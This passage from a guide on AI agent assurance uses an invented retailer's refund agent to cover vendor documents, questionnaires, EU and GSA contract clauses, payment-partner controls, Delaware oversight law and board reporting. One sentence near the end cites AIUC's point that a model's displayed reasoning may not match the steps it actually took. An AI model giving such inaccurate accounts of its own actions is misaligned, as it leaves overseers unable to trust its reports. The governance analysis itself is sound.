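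Staufer and colleagues found that an outside firm had tested whether attackers could break into Breeze, HubSpot's agent builder, but they found no published methods or results. A report presumably exists, and a customer could ask for it. Not publishing is still weak evidence of poor results, because a vendor with good results has a reason to publish them, but the vendor may also be withholding details that would help attackers.

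The index leaves out agents built for a single field, so most refund agents would not appear in it, and their buyers have to ask for the information themselves.

### The documents to request

A buyer could reasonably start with seven documents.

| Document | What the buyer can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| System description and intended use | What the vendor says it is selling, and which uses it rules out | Whether staff use the agent for something else |
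| Permissions and data flows | Which systems the agent can reach, and where customer data goes | Whether the live settings match the diagram |
| Suppliers and model versions | Whom the agent depends on, and which test results apply | When a supplier will next change something |
| Test summary | How one version did on one set of tasks | How it does on the buyer's own requests |
| Known limits | Which failures the vendor has already noticed | Failures it hasn't noticed |
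| Incident history | What has gone wrong, and how the vendor responded | Incidents that nobody detected or reported |
| Audit reports | What an outsider examined, and when | Everything outside the audit's scope |

The buyer can learn more by comparing the documents. Suppose the data-flow diagram shows customers' messages going to a translation service that isn't on the supplier list. Either the list is out of date or nobody at the vendor has assessed the translation company, and the buyer should find out which.

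The buyer should ask how many requests the incident history covers and how the vendor looks for errors, since "no incidents in 2026" means little if the vendor has three customers and waits for complaints.

The list of known limits may be the most useful of the seven, because a vendor has little reason to invent weaknesses. The retailer can send the kinds of request on the list to staff from the first day. An empty list suggests that the vendor hasn't looked hard for limits.

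The vendor can't supply all the evidence. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on an enterprise platform as a joint product, because the platform's provider can't foresee every use and the business using it can't inspect the model. A partner that connects to the retailer's agent therefore needs both the vendor's test summary and the retailer's settings.

### Questionnaires

Many buyers send a questionnaire as well, and some send nothing else. One source of questions is the AI Controls Matrix, the catalogue behind the STAR for AI scheme. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) explain how an auditor should use the matrix to examine a company that relies on other firms' AI, as the invented retailer does. Among other things, the auditor should check that:

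- the company's contracts state what audits its vendors must accept
- the company doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits, and has its own use of AI independently assessed at least once a year
- it approves agent tools on the basis of documented risk assessments, and monitors how staff use them
- it requires vendors to document what their agents can do and how they control them
- it has a way to review new model versions, and a fallback if one fails

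A payment company could turn these guidelines into questions for the retailer. To meet some of them, the retailer would need working records, such as prompt templates and change tickets, which are hard to produce after the fact. It could meet others with a well-written policy.

Public buyers also ask about AI, but not always about the product they are buying. The UK Government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* offers sample text that asks suppliers to disclose whether they used AI to write their tender. It doesn't prohibit using AI this way, and it compares the risks to those of using a bid writer. The disclosure doesn't help a buyer assess a product such as a refund agent, but AI-written answers also make questionnaires less informative. A language model can write a polished answer to almost any question, so a polished answer no longer shows that the supplier put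 effort into it.

Answers without records were weak evidence even before that. Suppose half of all vendors retest their agent after every model change, and all of these say so when a buyer asks. If 70% of the others also say yes, perhaps because a salesperson counted a quick look as a test, a yes raises the chance that a vendor retests only from 50% to 59%.

The buyer gets much stronger evidence by asking instead for the dated results of the last retest. Suppose 90% of vendors that retest can send results, and 5% of those that don't can put together something convincing. Then about 95% of the vendors that send results do retest.

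It also helps to record how the buyer knows each answer. Levy and Berger built their prototype auditor to separate confirmed findings from risks, unknowns and properties that an outsider can't verify. If the retailer has watched the payment system refuse a €201 refund, that is a confirmed finding. If the vendor says its model supplier doesn't train on customers' messages, the retailer can't check this from outside. It can ask for an audit report that covers the point, or put the promise in the contract so it has a remedy if the promise is false.

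### Contract terms

Public buyers in the EU can start from model contract clauses. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page offers a full version for high-risk AI and a "light" version for other systems. The light version, also available in Finnish as *Mallisopimuslausekkeet muiden kuin suuririskisten tekoälyjärjestelmien julkisia hankintoja varten* (2025), is a voluntary working document and does not represent the Commission's official position. The current edition dates from February 2025.

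Private companies can adapt the clauses. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map* recommends them to corporate legal departments, though it warns that even the light version may be excessive for many systems.

A retailer using the light version would have to add financial loss to the risks covered and payment decisions to the events logged. The light version requires the supplier to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which don't include overpaying a customer. Its logging clause covers only events that could lead to such a risk or to a substantial modification of the system. A supplier could therefore meet both clauses without recording any wrong refunds.

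| Term | Light EU clauses | The retailer's addition (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Tests before delivery, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance; the annex for accuracy levels is blank | At most nine wrong decisions in a random 1,000 each quarter |
| Model changes | Updated documents at least after every substantial modification | 30 days' notice of any new model version, with access to it for testing |
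| Incidents | The supplier corrects any breach of the clauses immediately and informs the buyer | Notice within 24 hours of a data leak or forbidden payment |
| Logs | The supplier keeps the logs it controls until the contract ends, then hands them over; real-time access is optional | A monthly export that includes every payment decision |
| Audit | Proof of compliance on request, but no right to inspect | One audit a year, and another after a serious incident |
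| Liability | The supplier covers third parties' claims over intellectual property and data protection | Repayment of losses above the agreed error rate |
| Insurance | Nothing | Yearly proof of cover, with any AI exclusions |

The annexes are also useful as a checklist for the document set. It covers dated and signed test reports, a description of any ready-made models the supplier used, and a list of relevant changes over the system's life, but not an incident history or outside audit reports.

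Several annexes are blank forms, and Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes that the clauses leave liability, acceptance and delivery deadlines to the main contract. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells warned that buyers using an earlier edition would need much more than the clauses. That still seems right, at least for accuracy, because a buyer that forgets to fill in the annex has no accuracy figure to hold the supplier to.

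**Performance levels** should allow for sampling error. A vendor whose true error rate is five in 1,000, well below the limit of nine, would still breach that limit by chance in about 3% of quarters, and would have about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in a three-year contract. A fair contract would therefore require a second, larger sample before any penalty. It should also say who decides what counts as a wrong refund, since the vendor will be tempted to blame the retailer's policy, and the retailer to blame the vendor's software.

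**Notice of model changes** is useful only if the buyer can test the new model before the old one disappears. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, wrote this into its 2026 terms. Its AI clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). It is a deviation from existing purchasing rules, and the agency can use such a deviation before it makes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

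The hypothetical retailer's red-team exercise took ten working days, so a week's notice would be too short even if nothing went wrong. Thirty days' notice leaves time for the exercise, a fix and a retest, as long as access begins on the first day. The contract should let the vendor apply urgent security fixes sooner and report them afterwards.

The vendor may not be able to promise 30 days if its own model supplier promises less. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the GSA's June draft dealt with this by extending its duties to the whole supply chain, including developers that have no contract with the government. A single retailer can't impose terms on the company behind GPT or Claude, and Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have the GSA's bargaining power. The retailer could more realistically ask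 its vendor to pass on any notice within two working days and to keep the old model running for as long as the supplier offers it.

**Incident notice** should come early enough for the buyer to meet its own deadlines. Under the GDPR, the buyer generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the authorities. A vendor that needs a week to finish its investigation should send a short first notice and add the details later.

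Audit rights are the largest gap in the light version. The high-risk version, which the European Commission (2025) hosts alongside it, lets the buyer audit the supplier once a calendar year and after any substantial modification. The supplier must provide information, let its staff be interviewed and open its premises. The buyer pays the auditor and reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds that the supplier breached its obligations. A retailer could copy these terms for an agent that isn't high-risk, perhaps with an exception so that the supplier doesn't lose its reimbursement over a trivial breach.

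**Liability** terms matter most when the vendor's standard cap is low. Suppose the vendor charges €5,000 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, or €60,000. A bad update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, and nobody notices for three months. The agent makes 900 extra wrong decisions, which cost €72,000 at €80 each. The retailer would bear at least €12,000 of that even if the vendor accepted full responsibility for the error.

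**Proof of insurance** shows whether the vendor could pay a larger claim. A standard certificate lists the insurer, the dates and the limit, but it may leave out the exclusions, so the retailer should ask whether the policy excludes AI. It should also ask whether all the vendor's customers share the limit. If one faulty update harms 100 customers in the same year, a shared limit of €2 million comes to an average of €20,000 each.

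### What the requests cost suppliers

Vendors have good reasons to resist some of these requests. Attackers could use a red-team record with the full text of successful attacks to exploit any weakness the vendor has not yet fixed. An incident history may identify other customers, and the agent's instructions may be much of what the vendor sells.

Answering questionnaires can also take up much of a small vendor's time. Suppose a vendor with eight employees has 40 customers, each of which sends its own questionnaire once a year. At 12 hours each, the questionnaires take 480 hours, more than a quarter of one person's working year. If a customer pays €3,000 a year and the vendor's time costs €60 an hour, answering one questionnaire costs 24% of that customer's fees. A vendor with 800 employees could give the job to a dedicated team. Heavy requests may therefore push buyers towards large vendors,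 whether or not their agents are better.

Suppliers can sometimes bargain as a group. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the US government, submitted *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The GSA had already rewritten its March draft after heavy criticism. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists supplier protections in connection with the June revision, including an exception for trade secrets, a cap on liability for decommissioning, and written notice with time to fix a problem before the government can end a contract for cause. Robles reports that the October clause includes some changes industry groups had asked for. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

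A small vendor negotiating with one retailer has no association behind it, but the two can usually find a compromise:

- The vendor prepares one set of answers and records a year for all its customers, and each customer asks only about what is missing.
- Customers read sensitive test records on a screen or under a confidentiality agreement, without taking copies.
- The vendor withholds the text of an attack until it has fixed the weakness, but reports the severity and the date of the fix at once.
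- Several customers share one audit and split the bill.
- The buyer asks for less when less is at stake. An agent that can only look up opening hours doesn't need a red-team report.

Sharing one audit saves the most work, but every customer then depends on what one auditor chose to examine. A customer with an unusual setup, such as an extra payment tool, still needs its own test of the part that differs.

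### A payment company decides

Suppose the invented retailer wants to move its refunds to a new payment company, which must decide whether to let the refund agent call its systems. As a financial firm, the payment company must manage its own technology risk under DORA. But the retailer is its customer, not its technology supplier, so DORA's rules on supplier contracts probably don't cover the agent, and the payment company has to set its own terms.

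The payment provider loses money if the agent pays out more than the retailer's balance and the retailer can't cover the difference. It could also suffer if someone steals the agent's credentials, or if a fault makes the agent repeat the same call thousands of times. Unlike the retailer, it has little reason to worry if a customer gets €90 they weren't owed, because the money comes from the retailer's balance.

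| Question | What the retailer sends (invented) | The payment company's response |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent do? | A list of permissions, including payments to new accounts | Rejects that permission and issues a credential that can only refund the original card |
| Does it resist attacks? | The red-team record: nine breaches, all fixed and retested | Accepts the record, but enforces the limits in its own system too |
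| How accurate is it? | Four errors in 1,000 random requests | Notes the result, but doesn't rely on it |
| How fast can the retailer stop it? | 45 minutes, from an unannounced test | Too slow, so it keeps its own switch |
| Whom can we call at night? | A name and a telephone number | Calls at 2 a.m. to check |
| Is the vendor secure? | A SOC 2 report for a period that ended in June | Asks what has changed since |

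The payment company can replace much of the evidence with controls because every payment goes through its systems. An insurer can't do this, so it needs more evidence about the same agent.

The remaining risk is the total amount the agent could refund. At 60 refunds an hour of up to €200 each, it could pay out €288,000 in a day. On a normal day it pays about 500 refunds averaging €60, or €30,000. The payment company therefore sets a daily cap of €60,000 and asks the retailer to keep the same amount in reserve. If the agent reaches the cap, refunds stop until a named member of the retailer's staff has checked the day's payments and topped up the reserve. The retailer points out that returns may more than double after Christmas, so the two companies agree that the retailer can request a higher cap in advance if it also raises the reserve.

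The retailer and the payment company disagree about paperwork. The payment company's standard questionnaire has 180 questions, many about data centres that the retailer doesn't own. The retailer offers the records in the table instead and answers the 15 questions they don't cover. The retailer's vendor won't send the text of the successful attacks, but shows it to one of the payment company's engineers on a video call.

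Before the retailer changes the agent's model or permissions, the contract requires it to give notice and run 50 trial refunds in the payment company's test system. Each side must tell the other within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has stolen the credentials. The payment company will send its own monthly record of every refund, which the retailer needs anyway to check the agent's log.

The payment company approves access for three months. By the end of that period, it will have its own record of about 45,000 refunds, including every attempt its system blocked. If the agent has repeatedly tried to refund more than an order was worth, the company can lower the cap or end the access, regardless of the results in the test summary.

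## What boards ask for and what they receive

The payment company can end the refund agent's access after three months if it dislikes the results. The hypothetical retailer's directors are responsible for everything the retailer does, including the work of agents that no AI regulator examines. They need evidence about the refund agent to oversee its risks, keep the retailer's public statements accurate and decide how much loss to accept.

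### The duty to oversee

The best-known law on directors' oversight comes from Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies. Shareholders there can sue directors on the company's behalf under a doctrine named after the 1996 *Caremark* case. They must show that the directors either set up no system for reporting risks to the board, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The directors must have acted in bad faith, knowing that they were neglecting their duty, so gross negligence isn't enough. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a claim against Meta's directors in July 2025 was perhaps the first such claim involving a public company director to reach trial.

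Boeing's board has faced two such suits. After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the court let the shareholders' claims proceed because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. Boeing settled, created a safety committee and put safety on the agenda of every board meeting. In January 2024 a door plug with missing bolts came off another 737 MAX in flight. Shareholders sued again, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of warnings in its own papers.

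The court dismissed those claims in August 2026. The law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that a report counts as a red flag only if it reaches the directors and clearly signals illegality or impending disaster. The directors must also have consciously ignored it, and it must be closely connected to the harm that followed. Boeing's directors had read that staff were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that the problem had not meaningfully improved by 2023. In the opinion published by the Delaware Courts, the judge did not consider this a red flag, because the same papers described the causes, new training and corrective plans.

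SolarWinds is a closer comparison for an ordinary business agent. In 2020 the software company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its main product, affecting up to 18,000 customers. According to the complaint, one board committee had received one cybersecurity briefing in the previous two years, and the full board had never discussed the subject. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the court still dismissed the shareholders' claim. They had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law, so the court treated the company's level of security as a business risk, which directors can misjudge without being liable.

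No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by May, as Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis noted in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026). Under the reasoning in SolarWinds, directors who never asked about a refund agent's overpayments would probably not be liable. Wrongful refusals are riskier because consumer law requires many refunds. Suppose internal audit told the board that the agent was refusing refunds to 3% of the customers legally owed them, and the board did nothing for a year. Shareholders could then point to a breach of law and an ignored warning, but they would still have to show serious harm to the company.

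The retailer is European, so its own country's company law would apply. Even in Delaware, fear of an oversight suit is only a modest reason to ask for evidence, because directors have won such suits whether their record was very extensive, as at Boeing, or very thin, as at SolarWinds.

### Public statements and acceptable losses

Directors may face more legal risk from what the company says about its controls than from the controls themselves. Arlen (2025), in *Directors' Caremark Liability for Fraudulent Disclosures to Customers about the Company's Cybersecurity*, argues that the SolarWinds shareholders should not have based their suit on weak security, because weak security rarely breaks the law, while misleading customers about it does. Arlen thinks the shareholders would probably have won if they had accused the directors of failing to oversee what the company told customers. The argument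 applies only where losing customers' trust could threaten the company's long-term value, which is more likely for a security-dependent software company than for a shoe retailer.

Arlen's remedy is useful to any board. Under it, a named committee takes responsibility for the statements, someone checks them against the facts, and management reports any material difference. If the invented retailer's website says "a person approves every refund above €200", the check would find the two November refunds that had no matching earlier approval. The retailer should correct the sentence, especially because some directors' and officers' policies now exclude claims over statements about AI.

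The board also has to decide how much loss is acceptable, which is mostly a commercial question. The refund agent's wrong decisions cost about €96,000 a year. If staff decided all 20,000 monthly requests at three minutes each and €30 an hour, they would cost €360,000 a year and also make mistakes. The board could reasonably accept the loss and set a limit of, say, €120,000 a year. An auditor can report whether losses stayed within that limit but can't set the limit for the board. Even AIUC, which sells certification, says in its *Response to Consultation* that the institution using an agent must decide whether the risk is acceptable.

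### Three lines and an outsider

Companies often divide responsibility for a risk into three lines: the people who run the activity, independent risk staff who challenge them, and internal auditors who check both. AIUC's submission applies this division to AI in financial institutions, and the same division works for a retailer.

| Who (invented) | Task | What the board receives |
|---|---|---|
| First line: head of customer service | Runs the agent within its limits | Purpose, exposure, test results, losses and incidents |
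| Second line: risk manager, who doesn't report to customer service | Challenges the tests, thresholds and limits | A written opinion, including any disagreement with the owner |
| Third line: internal audit | Checks that controls are well designed and worked | Conclusions on named claims, with exceptions |
| Outside accountant or security firm | Examines what nobody inside can examine independently or competently | A signed report, sent directly to the board's audit committee |

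AIUC recommends considering an outside assessor in many situations, including whenever an agent has substantial autonomy or affects customers. That would cover almost any refund agent, and AIUC would benefit from the extra work. A cheaper rule is to hire an outsider only when the company can't answer a question itself, or when an insurer or partner won't accept its answer.

A small retailer may have no internal auditors. A finance controller who had no part in choosing or running the agent could assess its risk instead, but the head of customer service couldn't. In a survey by the audit firm Schellman, 42% of respondents said the head of IT was mainly responsible for buying AI, and 37% said the head of IT was accountable when it went wrong. Where both are true, the board needs someone else to assess the risk, because the head of IT would also be defending the purchase.

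The board should see disagreements between the lines of defence. Suppose the head of customer service reports a 0.5% error rate and wants to raise the limit on automatic refunds to €500. The risk manager objects that nobody has tested how the agent handles refunds that large without human approval. If the board received only the summary "performing well, with minor issues", the directors would not know they had a decision to make.

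Managers can also be liable for keeping problems from the board. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* describes claims that a chief executive and a chief scientific officer failed to report known problems complying with American drug regulations. The court let these proceed but dismissed the claims against the finance chief, whose core responsibilities did not include drug regulation. It therefore helps to name an owner for each AI agent.

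### One page on the refund agent

The retailer's directors have perhaps ten minutes to discuss the refund agent at a quarterly meeting. A one-page report is enough if the supporting detail is available on request.

| Item | Entry for December 2026 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Exposure | 20,000 requests and about €900,000 in refunds a month. The agent could pay at most €288,000 in a day, or €60,000 once the new payment company's cap applies. |
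| Limits | €200 per order without approval; 60 refunds an hour; payment only to the account that paid for the order. Internal audit tested all three on 2 December. |
| Tests | Release 7 made four errors in 1,000 random requests. The red-team retest found no breach. |
| Monitoring | 24 errors in 4,800 sampled decisions over 12 months. Estimated loss €96,000 (95% range €61,000 to €142,000), against a limit of €120,000. |
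| Incidents in November | Controls blocked 11 forbidden payments; one went through and cost €180 |
| Changes | The vendor replaces the model on 20 January. All tests must be repeated first. |
| Open exceptions | Two of 412 refunds above €200 lacked a matching earlier approval, and one night's approval log is missing. The vendor's certificate excludes the payment tool. |
| Who can stop it | The manager on call or a named deputy. The last unannounced test took 45 minutes, in which the agent could have paid out €9,000. |
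| Decision needed | Keep the €200 limit until internal audit has confirmed that approvals work |

The range for the loss matters as much as the estimate. It extends above €120,000, so the directors can't be sure that losses stayed within their limit. They can pay for a larger sample or accept the uncertainty. (The loss estimate assumes that each wrong decision costs €80, which also deserves a check.)

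Debevoise notes that Boeing's records helped its directors because they gave the diagnosis, owner and response for each risk. In its entry for the missing approvals, the retailer might record that the approval screen lets staff retype the amount, that the head of finance systems will remove the amount field by 15 January, and that internal audit will then test 50 approvals. The minutes should record what the directors asked and decided.

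The owner's explanation of an incident should come from the log of the agent's actions. AIUC points out that the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took, so the agent's own account of a wrong payment is unverified.

Some events can't wait for the next meeting. The board could require a call within a day of any leak of customer data, any payment to a stranger, or losses of more than €20,000 in a week. It should keep this list short because, as Boeing's lawyers argued, red flags become meaningless if everything counts as one.

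### What four surveys measured

Many boards probably receive less than this. In Schellman's *2026 State of AI Governance* (2026), 54% of respondents said their organisation regularly reported on AI governance to the board or senior executives. Only 36% said their board regularly discussed AI from outside suppliers, the kind the invented retailer uses.

Four surveys are often quoted as evidence that companies aren't ready for scrutiny. Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026) and a Schellman survey (2026) asked about passing an audit. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit and security, asked about stopping AI systems. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) covered AI errors that had already reached people outside the company.

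| Survey | Who answered | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton | 950 senior leaders in the US | 78% "lack strong confidence" of passing an outside audit of their AI governance within 90 days; 48% of boards have set no AI governance expectations | Audit and advisory services |
| Schellman | 525 US professionals involved in AI governance, at companies with 500 or more employees | 74% believe they could pass an AI compliance audit today; 27% call their programme fully mature | AI audits and certification |
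| ISACA | More than 3,400 audit, security and privacy professionals worldwide | 56% don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident | Training and credentials |
| Workiva | 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals, 847 of them top executives | 26% of executives say internal audits found AI errors that had reached outsiders or board members | Reporting software |

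Grant Thornton's 78% and Schellman's 74% could both be right, because they use different cut-offs. Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* reports that 22% of respondents were "very confident" of passing, and the 78% are everyone else. Someone who was fairly confident would count towards the 78% and could still tell Schellman that their company would pass. If 22% of people were very confident, 52% fairly confident and 26% doubtful (an invented split), both surveys would be right about the same companies.

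The two firms also surveyed different people. Schellman's respondents worked on AI governance, while three-quarters of Grant Thornton's worked in operations or finance. Grant Thornton's *Without C-suite alignment, AI performance sputters* reports that 47% were very confident, apparently referring to technology chiefs. If that figure covers the survey's 234 IT respondents, only about 14% of the others were very confident. A board that asks only its head of IT may therefore get a more confident answer than others in the company would give.

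Neither survey checked whether anyone passed an audit. Grant Thornton acknowledges that there is no widely accepted standard for an independent audit of AI governance, so its respondents were predicting their results without a common set of criteria.

The wording became stronger with repetition. Grant Thornton's press release changed "strong confidence" to "full confidence". The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* describes leaders as "unsure whether they could pass", and Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* reported that nearly eight in ten said their company "couldn't pass". "Lack strong confidence" is awkward and easy to read as a polite no. Grant Thornton made a similar slip in its own report, which describes companies with fully integrated AI as ten times more likely to pass an audit than those still piloting it, although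 the underlying figures, 74% and 7%, are the shares that felt very confident.

Schellman's headline, that 74% of companies call themselves audit-ready and "Only 27% Actually Are", has a similar problem because the 27% comes from a question about maturity. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026), the 27% described their governance as mature, operational and continuously monitored. A company could fall short of that and still pass an audit.

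ISACA's 56% figure measures what respondents knew about how quickly an AI system could be stopped, and an auditor may not know this even when the on-call engineer does. ISACA later found that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down AI. This is more worrying, because without such a process anyone at the company would be guessing how long a shutdown takes.

Workiva's 26% is hard to interpret without knowing how many documents the auditors read. Executives at a company that never looks for AI errors will truthfully say that audits have found none, so a higher figure could partly reflect better auditing. CFOtech UK reversed the finding, reporting that auditors caught the mistakes before they reached the board or outsiders. Workiva's finding is still a reason to check every figure in the one-page report against the logs if the retailer uses AI to draft it.

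All four sponsors sell something that a worried director might buy. This doesn't make the answers false, but a sponsor chooses the questions, the cut-off and the headline. Grant Thornton's headline would have been less alarming if it had reported how many leaders expected to fail. Comparing companies' predictions with real audit results would give better evidence. A board can do this on a small scale by asking the agent's owner to predict how many refunds above €200 lacked approval, then having internal audit count them.

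### When assurance costs too much

A check is worth paying for if it prevents more loss than it costs. If the refund agent's error rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the retailer loses an extra €8,000 a month until someone notices. Reading 400 random decisions a month costs €7,200 a year at €30 an hour, and catches a doubling after 2.7 months on average. If the doubling would otherwise have gone unnoticed for a year, the check saves about €74,000 each time, so it pays for itself if the error rate doubles at least once in ten years.

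Reading 2,000 decisions a month would catch the doubling after 1.2 months, which would save another €12,000 each time but cost an extra €28,800 a year. The extra reading would be worth the money only if the doubling happened more than twice a year, and an agent that unreliable probably shouldn't be paying refunds.

This arithmetic works best for small, frequent losses. Nobody knows the chance of a €2 million data leak well enough to calculate what a red-team exercise is worth. The arithmetic also leaves out the losses of customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because the retailer keeps their money. If the board counts only the retailer's losses, these errors will look profitable, so it should count the customers' losses too.

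Excessive review can slow a business down as well as increase the auditor's bill. Tom Puthiyamadam of Grant Thornton says that central review bodies get overwhelmed and cause delays without reducing risk. He recommends setting policy centrally and letting trained reviewers in each division assess individual systems, in more depth where the risk is higher. A company can start by grading each system on what it can do without approval, how reversible its actions are, and how much harm it could do before someone stops it.

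| | Refund agent (invented) | Internal tool that summarises meetings (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Pays up to €200 | Writes text for staff to read |
| Reversibility | The retailer can rarely recover a refund | A reader can check the recording and correct the summary |
| Scale | Up to €9,000 before someone stops it | Usually one meeting at a time |
| Evidence | Performance tests, red teaming, monthly samples, stop tests and an audit of the €200 limit | A named owner, a check of who can read the summaries, the supplier's security report and 30 summaries read each quarter |
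| Board report | One page every quarter | One line in a yearly list |

Suppose the summarising tool produces 3,000 summaries a month, 2% contain a serious mistake, and each mistake wastes €10 of staff time. The total loss is €7,200 a year. If the refund agent's full set of tests and audits costs €40,000, running them on the summarising tool would lose money even if they eliminated every mistake.

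The three grades shouldn't be averaged, because an agent that can irreversibly delete the customer database is unsafe even if it does little else. A company can also lower a grade by reducing the agent's authority, for instance with an hourly cap on refunds, which may be cheaper than buying more evidence.

Systems with low risk grades can still create a large risk together. If the retailer has 40 AI tools and 30 use the same model, an outage of that model could interrupt work in every department. AIUC suggests tracking how many business lines depend on a common model, and the board's yearly list is a good place for that number.

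The retailer should require the tool's owner to regrade it before anyone connects it to another system or shares its output with a new audience. If staff start sending the tool's meeting summaries to customers, a mistake could become a promise that the retailer has to keep. If someone connects the tool to email so that it can send the summaries itself, it can also leak a confidential discussion before anyone has read the summary.
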